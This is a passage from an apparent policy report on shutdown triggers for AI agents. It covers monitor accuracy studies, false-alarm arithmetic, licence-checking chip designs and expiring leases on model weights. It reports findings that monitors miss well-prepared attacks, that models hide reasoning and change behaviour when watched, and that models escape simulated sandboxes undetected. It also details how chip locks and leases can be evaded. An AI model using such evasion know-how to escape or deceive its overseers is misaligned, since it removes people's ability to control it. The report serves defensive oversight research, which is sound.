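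METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security during a three-week exercise, though none severely undermined the main claims of the risk report.

A newer test shows how much a monitor's measured accuracy depends on the quality of the attacks. In results published on 23 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a retired OpenAI monitor built on GPT-5.4 review an agent built on Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller model (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). The agent worked through 30 cloud-computing tasks with a secret instruction to do something harmful. The monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of the successful harmful actions in standard attacks, and nearly 23% in better-prepared ones.

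A laboratory that had seen only the first result could have certified that the monitor missed at most one harmful action in 200, when the true figure against a capable adversary was closer to one in four. According to *Các bài kiểm tra an toàn AI Agent*, an account of the study in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên, AISI had not tuned the attacks to this monitor. Keeping a monitor's design secret may therefore protect it less than an operator would hope. The agent was also less capable than the monitor, and in practice the agent could be the more capable of the two.

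Giving the monitor more information doesn't always help. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation in which AISI used one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to check logs where another, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the agent's full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of logs, so the exact figures deserve some caution. One possible explanation is that a plausible justification makes a bad action look acceptable. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports a related finding that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

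In other experiments that Exame cites, the written reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. Results from a monitor that saw only actions may therefore not apply to one that also reads reasoning, and vice versa, so the laboratory should test the monitor with the same evidence it will receive after deployment.

### Models that are becoming harder to monitor

Even an accurate measurement may not stay accurate as the models change. AISI defines *monitorability* as how well monitors can catch a particular AI system. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

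One of those properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without visible working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI tested was about six minutes. A monitor that relies on written reasoning can't detect planning that the model doesn't write down. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

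AISI also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of the runs there ended in an undetected escape.

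The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. This suggests that operators can make a weak classifier more effective by building a stronger sandbox around the agent, so that a successful escape takes many conspicuous steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. A certificate for a classifier should therefore name the model it covers and expire when the operator replaces that model.

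Whether the agent knows about the monitor may also matter. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. An operator can hardly keep the existence of a certified trigger secret, so the laboratory should run at least some tests in which the agent knows about it.

### One dangerous session in a million

False alarms create a different problem, which arises even with a very accurate classifier. Suppose an operator runs one million sessions a day, of which one is truly dangerous. Its classifier detects 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless ones. On an average day:

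*correct alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9*

*false alarms = 999,999 × 0.0001 ≈ 100*

*share of alarms that are correct = 0.9 / (0.9 + 100) ≈ 0.9%*

If every alarm stopped a session, the trigger would make about 111 wrongful stops for each correct one. This is a base-rate problem, because harmless sessions so outnumber dangerous ones that even a tiny error rate among them produces most of the alarms. Catching more of the dangerous sessions would barely improve the ratio, since a classifier that caught all of them would still make 100 wrongful stops a day for each correct one.

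The false-alarm rate has to fall. For half of the alarms to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only 0.9 sessions a day, or about one in 1.1 million. A laboratory that tests three million harmless sessions without a false alarm can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in a million. The operator in the example handles that many sessions in three days.

The 90% detection rate is much harder to confirm. Dangerous sessions occur once a day, and those the classifier misses produce no alarm. The laboratory has to rely on simulated attacks, and AISI's November test shows how misleading the result can be if those attacks are weak.

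Checking in stages, as OpenAI does, reduces false alarms while losing few correct ones. Suppose an automated investigator examines only the 101 or so sessions flagged each day, dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the correct ones. About one false alarm and 0.81 correct alarms a day would remain. This assumes the investigator's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, which may be optimistic. According to Exame, AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, so a second model might overlook the same attacks and accept the same false alarms.

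The base rate also depends on what the classifier monitors. Suppose the same classifier covers 1,000 sessions in which a developer is testing a new model's hacking ability, and ten of them turn dangerous. It would raise nine correct alarms and about 0.1 false ones, so roughly 99% of its alarms would be right. Automatic shutdown makes far more sense there than for ordinary clients, partly because a wrongful stop only delays a test. OpenAI's plan to terminate evaluations when nobody answers a page fits this reasoning.

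### Automatic firing, human confirmation and graded responses

Whether an alarm should stop anything automatically depends on what the stop would interrupt. With about 111 false alarms for every correct one, automatic stops are worthwhile only if one correct stop prevents more harm than 111 wrongful stops cause. If a wrongful stop interrupts one client for ten minutes, 111 of them take up less than 19 hours of clients' time, which is reasonable for preventing an intrusion. If each alarm shut down the whole model, every client would lose service about once every 14 minutes, which would make the model unusable.

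Human confirmation would filter out many of the false alarms. At 30 minutes each, 101 alarms a day would take about 50 hours of work, or six to seven people on eight-hour shifts, which a large company could afford. Inattention is a bigger problem. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99% of the time, so reviewers would struggle to stay attentive, and managers would struggle to notice when one had stopped looking. The agent also keeps working while the reviewer decides.

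Human confirmation also creates a problem for the verifier, because the reviewers usually work for the operator. An employee who can dismiss a false alarm can also dismiss a correct one that would be expensive to act on. The requirement could make the operator send the regulator a record of every dismissal, with the evidence behind it, so the regulator can recheck a sample.

A graded response avoids some of these problems by taking a small action first and then asking for confirmation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that works this way, which the company introduced for an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The monitor reviews the session as a whole, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work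 and may let it continue.

OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and then tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases of misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. A false alarm in this design pauses the session until the user responds. But the user who decides whether to resume also wants the task finished. That may be acceptable with a careless operator, but an evasive company could resume every session.

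Commercial tools already let operators choose how much to stop. Axios describes a Salesforce product, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch, that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. In the rented hall, a classifier's alarm could pause one session immediately, and the operator's staff could resume it after a recorded review. If the automated investigator's finding supported the alarm, only the regulator could allow the session to resume. A pattern across many sessions would be referred to the officer at the regulator, who would decide whether to stop them all within the deadline already set.

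A regulator who wanted the whole hall to stop without a human decision would do better to tie that stop to an expired licence than to a classifier. A licence can also expire by mistake, for example because of a broken clock or a failed connection, but the laboratory can test for those faults before deployment without predicting how the agent might misbehave.

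## Building chips that stop without a fresh licence

An expired licence can stop the rented hall only if every chip in it stops working without a valid one. No AI chip on the market appears to do this, but Petrie has published two designs. The 2024 version adds a licence check to the firmware of existing chips. The 2025 version builds thousands of copies of the check into the circuits of new chips, so even someone who opens a chip will struggle to remove them all.

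### A licence check in firmware

In Petrie's 2024 design, a licence is a small signed file with three entries: how many clock cycles it allows, which chip it is for, and an ID number of its own. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Once secure boot has accepted the firmware, the chip goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a licence in its non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.
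2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence's ID is higher than any it has already used, that the allowance is a reasonable number (not negative, for instance), and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it has none and does no computation until one arrives.
4. If a licence passes, the chip records its ID as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
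5. The meter falls with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

In the fourth step of Petrie's design, the chip marks the licence as used before adding the allowance. If it added the allowance first, a power cut between the two actions would leave the licence unmarked and usable again. With Petrie's order, a power cut at that point means the operator loses the licence without receiving its allowance.

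The regulator's public key is part of the firmware, so an operator can't swap in a different key without breaking the manufacturer's signature. Petrie would let manufacturers deliver licences through their existing servers but wouldn't let them decide who gets one, since refusing a customer would be bad publicity for them. The operator of a hall with no internet connection could email the regulator a list of the hall's chip IDs and carry the licences in by hand.

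Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they track running time closely. O'Gara and colleagues list other quantities a meter could measure, including energy, arithmetic operations and data moved to memory.

A licence measured in clock cycles lasts longer on a slower chip. The example licence, which lasts just under six days at two billion cycles a second, would last nearly twelve at half that speed. The chip does the same amount of work either way, which is what matters for limiting a training run, but an agent that has broken into a client's server could use the extra six days. If the requirement sets a limit in hours, the laboratory should therefore calculate the licence's cycle count from the slowest speed at which the chip can usefully run the agent.

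### Old licences and saved ones

Checking the licence ID prevents reuse only if the operator can't alter the chip's record of past licences. Ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite. Signing the record would stop crude edits, but an operator could still restore an earlier copy, whose signature would still be valid. Petrie prefers a counter made of fuses, tiny links that the chip can burn but never repair. Rollback protection already uses a similar one-way counter to track firmware versions.

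A chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits in its fuse memory, which limits how many licences it can accept. If it had 100 and burned one per licence, the six-day licences in the example would use them up in about 20 months. To make them last five years, each licence would have to cover 18 days, far beyond the 25-hour limit for the rented hall. Daily licences would need about 1,800 bits over those five years. Restarts would use up more, because the chip loses the rest of its current licence when the power goes off.

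Petrie's fallback avoids the record by having the chip request a licence for a new nonce at each start. This makes the firmware more complex and prevents the chip from restarting until it has exchanged messages with the regulator, but it is probably the only way to combine short licences with a small fuse memory.

An operator could also try to use one licence on thousands of chips. The chip ID in the licence prevents this as long as the operator can't change the ID stored in the chip.

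Stockpiling is harder to prevent, since a saved licence is genuine. Even if the regulator waits for proof that old licences are spent, as Petrie suggests, an operator who wants to avoid interruptions needs the next licence before the current one runs out. In the worst case, a chip could therefore keep running for close to two licence periods after the regulator stops issuing licences, so a regulator who can tolerate one day of continued running should issue 12-hour licences.

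The proof would have to come from the chips' attestation reports. Nvidia's data-centre monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It also supports the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation. A regulator overseeing H100s would need to collect the reports some other way, and might have to ask Nvidia to add licence use to them.

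### What the firmware design relies on

Petrie considers two existing features essential: firmware verification with rollback protection, and non-volatile memory that an attacker can't easily modify. The memory is unnecessary if the chip requests a new licence every time it starts. Attestation, redundant meters and tamper evidence are useful additions.

Petrie concludes that the H100 has both essential features because Nvidia's product brief lists rollback protection, which requires secure memory to store the version number. The inference is reasonable, but the brief is a sales document, and nobody outside Nvidia can tell from it how much of that memory is free.

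The design's main weakness, as Petrie acknowledges, is its vulnerability to physical attacks on the hardware. Such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, so Petrie presents the scheme as a partial solution that makes evasion harder and more expensive.

Some of the software problems are also unsolved. An operator might find a way to use the chip without the meter being checked against the allowance, so Petrie would tie that check to operations that run constantly and are hard to switch off. For attacks that disable the halting mechanism, Petrie says only that the defence depends on how the manufacturer builds it. A laboratory would need that detail before it could certify anything, because the halting mechanism is the part of the trigger that stops the agent.

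Signed firmware with a flawed licence check would cause the same problem as firmware from before the scheme, because a chip could keep running it until someone raised that chip's rollback counter.

The firmware design is therefore suited to guarding against the evasive company described in the requirement, which edits logs and cuts cables but doesn't open chips. It would give little assurance against a covert project with its own hardware laboratory.

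### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 design is aimed at that covert project and is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. Each chip has thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each running its own dead-man switch, instead of one check in firmware.

Each block has its own nonce, signature check and allowance that starts at zero, and each needs its own licence. These otherwise work as described earlier. An attacker can control everything outside the block, including the processor that collects the nonces, without weakening the check.

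Each block also does a small job that the chip can't work without, such as adding numbers or routing packets of data. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing that job. A chip with thousands of broken adders and misrouted packets produces useless output, so the lock doesn't need a separate mechanism to switch the chip off.

The cost in space is small. A compact circuit for checking signatures takes about 9,000 logic gates, and a random-number generator can take as few as 70 transistors. At four transistors a gate, a block needs 36,000 transistors for the signature circuit, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000 in all. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors:

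*10,000 × 40,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%*

This figure is a share of the chip's transistors. The blocks' share of the chip's area should be similar, though this depends on how densely the manufacturer can pack them. Finding places for 10,000 blocks among circuits with tight timing may cost more than the silicon itself.

### Why many locks favour the defender

Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs to find only one hole while the defender has to close them all. For someone trying to unlock a chip with Petrie's blocks, the odds are the other way round. Suppose an attacker has a technique that disables one block without damaging the logic beside it 99.9% of the time. With a single block, the technique nearly always works. With 10,000 blocks, the chance of getting through all of them is:

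*0.999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.000045*

or about one chip in 22,000. But an attacker who raised the success rate to 99.99% per block would unlock 37% of chips, so the protection depends heavily on how delicate each attack is. Petrie would make it more delicate by placing the security transistors right next to the logic they control, and by varying the timing of the checks so that one disturbance can't upset them all at once.

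Petrie says in the introduction that an attacker has to defeat every block, but later says the majority. The number depends on the chip's layout. If half of the chip could work without the other half, an attacker might settle for unlocking that half. There could also be routes through the chip that bypass every block. Petrie's defence is to audit the layout and confirm that several blocks control each route.

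The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently. Adding blocks does not protect against a weakness they all share, such as a stolen signing key, a broken signature algorithm or an error copied into every block. Petrie would therefore mix several designs on one chip, including some that should resist quantum computers and some that use secret keys instead of public ones.

One proposed block uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authorizer. Each nonce selects 50 bits, and a valid licence must contain their values. After roughly 100 monthly licences over five years, the operator would have seen at most half of the secret. Petrie reasons that a forger would then have to guess 25 bits, which takes about 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or a year at one attempt a second.

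That estimate is too generous, because some nonces would happen to select mostly bits the forger already knew. If every attempt comes with a fresh nonce, each bit has a 50% chance of being known and a 25% chance of being guessed correctly, so one attempt succeeds with probability:

*0.75<sup>50</sup> ≈ 1 in 1.8 million*

With one-second delays for generating the nonce and checking the licence, a forger would need about six weeks on average. An easy fix is to double the secret to 20,000 bits. The forger then knows at most a quarter of the secret, and the average time rises to about a thousand years.

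### The chance of a repeated nonce

An old licence would work again if a block happened to generate a nonce that the authorizer had already signed. The probability of 10<sup>-25</sup> quoted earlier assumes 36 trillion past licences, but the inputs in Petrie's footnote give a smaller total:

*1,000 blocks × 1,000,000 chips × 2 licences a day × 365 days × 5 years = 3.65 trillion*

A 128-bit nonce has 2<sup>128</sup>, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, possible values. The chance that a new one matches a past licence is therefore:

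*3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup> / 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>-26</sup>*

The printed probability is ten times too high, which makes the design look slightly weaker than it is. It would be about right if each chip had 10,000 blocks instead of 1,000, because the total would then be 36.5 trillion.

This conclusion holds even if the attacker tries constantly. If all ten billion blocks across a million such chips generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of any nonce matching one in an archive of 36.5 trillion licences would be about one in six million. A match would free one block on one chip for one licence period.

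A poor random-number generator could undermine this. If a manufacturing fault left only 40 bits of a nonce truly random, the nonce could take only 1.1 trillion values. An archive of 3.65 trillion licences would cover about 96% of them, so old licences would work almost every time. Petrie acknowledges that the integrity of these generators is hard to verify and suggests combining several sources of randomness. Some blocks could instead form each nonce from a fixed block number and a counter, which takes about 2,000 one-time memory bits for five years of daily licences. However, writing those bits requires a high voltage from outside the block, which an attacker might be able to cut off.

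The authorizer also can't tell which chip a random nonce came from, because a block in the main design holds no secret it could use to sign its request. An operator with permission to run 1,000 chips could send in nonces from a different 1,000. The authorizer can limit how many licences it signs, but to control which chips get them, it would need attestation from another part of the chip or separate signing keys for different batches of chips.

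An operator could also stockpile allowance within a block if the authorizer signed requests too quickly, because each licence adds to the remaining allowance and the published design sets no maximum. An idle chip would keep that reserve, because the allowance falls only when the block does work. A maximum built into each block would solve this. The reserve also vanishes when the chip loses power, so a regulator who could cut the building's electricity could clear it.

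### The cost of 10,000 ways to fail

The same redundancy that frustrates an attacker can hurt an honest operator. If any one of the 10,000 blocks can halt the chip, then the chip is only as reliable as all of them together. Suppose each block has a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life. The share of chips lost is:

*1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 1%*

In the rented hall, about ten of the 1,000 chips would eventually stop for no good reason. Chip designers could reduce the loss by providing a spare route around a single faulty block, much as manufacturers already sell chips with some defective cores switched off. The effect is large:

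| Chance that a block fails during the chip's life | Chips lost if one fault halts the chip | Chips lost if the chip tolerates one fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.0% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 0.00005% |

An attacker could use the spare route too, but would still have to defeat the other 9,999 blocks. These figures again assume that faults are independent. A design error would affect every block on every chip, and a spare route would not help. Petrie expects manufacturers to control this risk with the methods they use for other repeated circuits. That may be right, though few of those circuits are designed to stop the chip from working.

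Renewing the licences also takes much more work. The firmware design needs one signature per chip, or 1,000 for the hall. With 10,000 blocks on each chip, the authorizer has to produce ten million signatures at every renewal, which averages 116 a second for daily licences and more than 900 a second for three-hour licences. A well-equipped authorizer could do this, but a failure in its signing service would affect far more than a thousand messages.

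Renewal also requires sending data out of the hall. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of nonces per chip, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send 160 kilobytes per renewal and the whole hall would send 160 megabytes. Operators of isolated data centres may object, because a compromised chip could disguise stolen data as random numbers. At one renewal a day, stealing a terabyte of model weights this way would take about 17 years, but a single nonce could hold a 16-character password.

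### Two circuit designs from Princeton

Two undergraduate theses from Princeton University, both dated April 2026, take other approaches to stopping a chip. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) describes a stop-on-signal design, in which a trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte encrypted message and a small circuit on the chip disables or slows computation when it arrives. The circuit reads the message from the chip's memory-write path, where it is hidden from both the operating system and the AI model. It then checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip, and a counter prevents anyone from replaying an old one.

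Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a millionth of a second at two billion cycles a second. That delay is negligible compared with the 30 minutes OpenAI gives its staff to dismiss an alarm. The circuit takes up less than one millionth of the chip's area. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, that is equivalent to at most 80,000 transistors, or two of Petrie's blocks.

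The harder problem is getting the message to the chip when the operator or the agent wants to block it. Forzani tried hiding the message in ordinary sentences, encoding its bytes in the model's numerical representations of their meanings. In principle, this makes the message difficult to filter out without also blocking normal text. But the sentences were odd enough for a statistical test to detect, and the decoding program behaved differently from normal use of the model. An operator who noticed either could block the message and keep the chips running.

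Forzani's design also differs from Petrie's main design in storing a secret key on the chip, rather than only a public key. Someone who extracted the secret key could forge triggers and stop the chip, so each chip would need its own key to keep one theft from affecting the rest. The design also uses a toggle. If each valid message reverses the current state, a sender who isn't sure whether the first message arrived can't safely send another, since it might switch the chip back on.

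In *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) studies how to slow a chip down. Malek simulated a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and measured how removing different memory resources affected its performance. Cutting shared memory banks worked well for slowing the chip. Shared memory is a small, fast store that neighbouring processing units use to exchange data. Its banks can deliver data at the same time, so with fewer banks, less data reaches the units at once. Malek then designed a circuit that can cut banks while the chip is running.

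A chip could slow down for a few hours after its licence expired and halt only later, so that a lost connection would do less damage to an honest operator. The regulator would have to count those hours in its time limit, because a slow agent can still cause harm. A laboratory would also need to test how much each speed setting slows the particular model in use, whereas a complete halt has the same effect on every model.

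Forzani tested the circuit in register-transfer-level descriptions (the code from which engineers produce a chip's layout) of two graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. Malek's circuit is at the same stage. This is good evidence that the logic can work in the settings they tried, but it doesn't show how a manufactured chip would behave under attack or after years of heat and heavy use.

### What has reached production

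None of these four designs appears to have reached production chips. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, the processor licensing mentioned earlier, which shows that a manufacturer can ship a chip whose functions depend on a licence. However, it does not halt the whole processor when the licence lapses, and Intel had no reason to defend it against a billion-dollar attack.

Nvidia told Reuters that no feature in its chips lets Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely, in a statement quoted in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. If accurate, the statement rules out a hidden stop signal, and Nvidia has never announced a licence that expires. Sharma (2026), in the newspaper column *Kill switch*, also finds no widely documented case of a major chipmaker admitting that it had remotely disabled a customer's chips over an export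 violation.

Nvidia also objects in principle. Its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that attackers can exploit, and compares it to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip with built-in government access in which researchers found fundamental flaws. The objection is strong against a design like Forzani's if many chips share one key. Petrie's blocks remove the single point of failure from the chip, but the authorizer's signing key is still a single point of failure unless several parties have to sign.

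Nvidia does deploy location and identity checking. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it. This could help a regulator count the chips in a hall and notice when one goes missing, but it can't stop the chips from running.

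The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location checks on exported AI chips and a study of further measures, including ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. A licence check could have been one such measure. The later text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), says that nothing in it directs the government to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. It also exempts chips inside the United States.

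Congressional leaders have approved attaching the bill to the annual defence package with minimal changes, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (4 December 2026). Even if the package passes, manufacturers will probably have no legal duty to build a shutdown trigger. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to go further next year with a bill requiring each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before it connects, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

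Manufacturers' public statements may be a poor guide to what they could build. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed the account. The conversation was also about tracking chips, which is easier than locking them.

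### How long it would take

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. In the best case, the scheme could reach both new and already-sold chips within 12 months. Petrie expected the work to be simpler than the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia added to some graphics cards in 2021, because a licence check doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of work. About two years later, no manufacturer has announced such firmware. The estimate covers the engineering, but manufacturers have lacked a reason to do it.

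Operators would also have to install the update. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment under export rules.

New hardware takes longer to develop than firmware. Petrie (2024) estimates two to four years for a hardware version, which is close to Ansari's estimate. Both draw on the same CNAS study, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) estimate under a year for firmware licensing, with low resistance to tampering, and several years for redesigned hardware, with high resistance. They take both times from papers that Petrie wrote or co-wrote. No chip manufacturer has published its own estimate.

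Older chips would remain in use after chips with security blocks went on sale. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had security blocks from a certain date, chips without them would provide half of the total ten months later and about 6% after 40 months. That 6% would still be as much computing power as all Nvidia's chips provided on the starting date.

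## Putting expiry dates on model weights and agent credentials

An agent needs model weights to run and credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, to act on other computers. Chips with built-in locks may be years away, but companies can put expiry dates on both the weights and the credentials using hardware they can already buy. An expiry date on the weights will not stop someone who has an unencrypted copy from running the model. The agent may also keep running after its credentials expire, though it can no longer use any service that checks them.

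### How a lease on weights works

Model weights are a file, and a file can't make itself stop working on a given date. The expiry date therefore applies to the decryption key. The operator stores only encrypted weights, and a separate computer, the key server, releases the key only to hardware that passes attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design in which a small program, the loader, decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, that environment also protects the chip's memory and the links between chips, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

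Suppose the regulator runs the key server for the rented hall and grants one-hour leases. The loader received the key when it started, and its current lease ends at 10:00. A renewal takes five steps:

1. At 9:45 the loader asks the key server for a nonce.
2. The hardware signs a report containing the nonce, fingerprints of the firmware and the loader, the security settings of the AI chips, and a public key that the loader has just generated.
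3. The key server compares the report with a list of approved values and checks that the regulator still permits the agent to run.
4. The server signs a lease ending at 11:00, encrypts it with the loader's new public key and sends it back.
5. The loader checks the signature and moves its deadline to 11:00.

At 10:40 the officer at the regulator orders a stop. The loader's request at 10:45 passes every hardware check, but the regulator no longer permits the agent to run, so the server withholds the key. At 11:00 the loader erases its existing key and the decrypted weights, and the agent stops. If the company's staff restart the machine, the loader has only the encrypted file and must request the key again. If they install a loader that doesn't enforce the deadline, the server withholds the key because that loader's fingerprint isn't on the list.

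In the worst case, the officer decides just after the 9:45 renewal, and the agent runs for another 75 minutes. Adding 30 minutes each for detection and decision brings the total to 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 25 hours for daily chip licences.

Commercial systems already implement most of this exchange, but not the deadline. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes a similar exchange and lists stale evidence, unexpected firmware and disabled security features among the grounds for refusing the key. The loader needs the key only once, to decrypt the weights, so withholding it later has no effect on a model already in memory. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* includes a test in which the model's owner disables the key and decryption should then fail at boot or startup. None of the tests covers disabling the key while the model is running. Anyone who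 wants a lease that applies to a running model has to build the timed erasure into the loader, and the laboratory has to test it separately.

The operator may also be able to interfere with the timer. Cohere's *Security Model* for its encrypted model service acknowledges that whoever runs the infrastructure can stop and restart the protected environment. If the environment's clock stops too, an operator might freeze it with 20 minutes left on the lease and resume it a week later with the same 20 minutes left. The laboratory should test both freezing the machine and slowing its clock. The loader could also cap the number of words the model produces, which would limit the total work but not when it happens.

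### Expiry binds only while no usable plain copy exists

A lease on weights stops a model only while no usable unencrypted copy exists outside the hardware that enforces the lease. Such a copy could be an old backup, a checkpoint saved during training, or a compressed version that works almost as well. An encrypted copy also defeats the lease if somebody can get the key without passing the server's checks.

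This is a serious problem for the rented hall, because the operator trained the model and had the unencrypted weights before any lease began, whereas key-release systems mostly protect a model's owner from the company that hosts it. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss two remedies: the owner can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights after encrypting them, or train the model inside a trusted execution environment so that even the owner never sees the weights. Destruction is hard to verify, because attestation can show what a machine is running but not that nobody kept a copy elsewhere. Training inside a trusted execution environment would provide better evidence, but the paper does not cover how to design such a system.

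*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building this protection into the chip. Weights would have to be encrypted before leaving the device, possibly so that only specific other devices could decrypt them. If every chip used in training worked this way, an unencrypted copy might never exist outside the hardware, but nobody has built such a chip.

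Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account, edits the key server's policy and decrypts the weights without touching the protected hardware. They suggest keeping the key server offline except when a model needs to load. That works if models load only occasionally, but it conflicts with one-hour leases because the server has to be available all day to renew them.

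How much a lease achieves depends on where the weights are:

- **Hosted models** stay on machines run by the developer or a cloud company, and clients only send requests. The developer can already end the service by switching it off, so a lease adds assurance against the developer only if the developer has no plain copy. The verifier has to trace the weights from training onward, including every server and backup that held them unencrypted. It also has to check who can change the key server's policy, and compare the record of key releases with the machines that are supposed to run the model.
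- **Weights installed at a customer's site** are the best case for a lease, because the customer need never receive a plain copy. Nvidia's reference architecture delivers the weights encrypted and releases the key only after attestation. The verifier should inspect the loader's code, confirm that the installed program was built from it, and test the timed erasure. It should also check the emergency procedures. In Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling*, staff can replace a failed machine in an emergency, but this doesn't give them unencrypted keys.
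- **Stolen weights** are useless to a thief who has only the encrypted file. A thief with the plain weights can run them indefinitely, whatever the lease on the original copy says. The verifier can look for places where someone could have taken a plain copy, but it can't prove that nobody did.
- **Published weights** are plain copies by definition, so a lease on them has no effect. A developer could publish encrypted weights and lease the key to each user's hardware, but that would amount to a customer-site installation with a very large number of customers. If one of them extracted the plain weights and shared them, the lease would no longer restrain anybody.

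The customer-site design has become more practical. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips. Nvidia's *Release Notes* now list support for multiple Blackwell B200 chips. Physical access is still a weakness, and Cohere says its service does not protect against attacks such as probing the chip or analysing its power use.

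### Networks that run only with a key

Some researchers have tried to build the restriction into the network, so that a copied file is little use on other machines. In *LLA* (2025), the developer adds modules that shuffle the network's intermediate values and adjusts the weights to match a secret key. The model runs normally on a chip containing that key but performs substantially worse with a wrong one.

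*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) distinguishes hard locks, which prevent use on other hardware, from soft locks, which only make the model slower or less efficient there. One of its soft locks stores weights in a 4-bit format that only two widely available hardware platforms supported. Such a lock would weaken as other manufacturers adopted the format.

*Tessera* (2026), a design for small devices, encrypts each model's key so that only one device can open it. The encrypted package contains the key and a fingerprint of the approved program, but no date.

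These designs control where a model runs but set no time limit. A chip with the right LLA key keeps it until something removes it. Removing the key on schedule would require a clock and an authorizer, as with any other lease, and the developer would still have the original, unlocked network.

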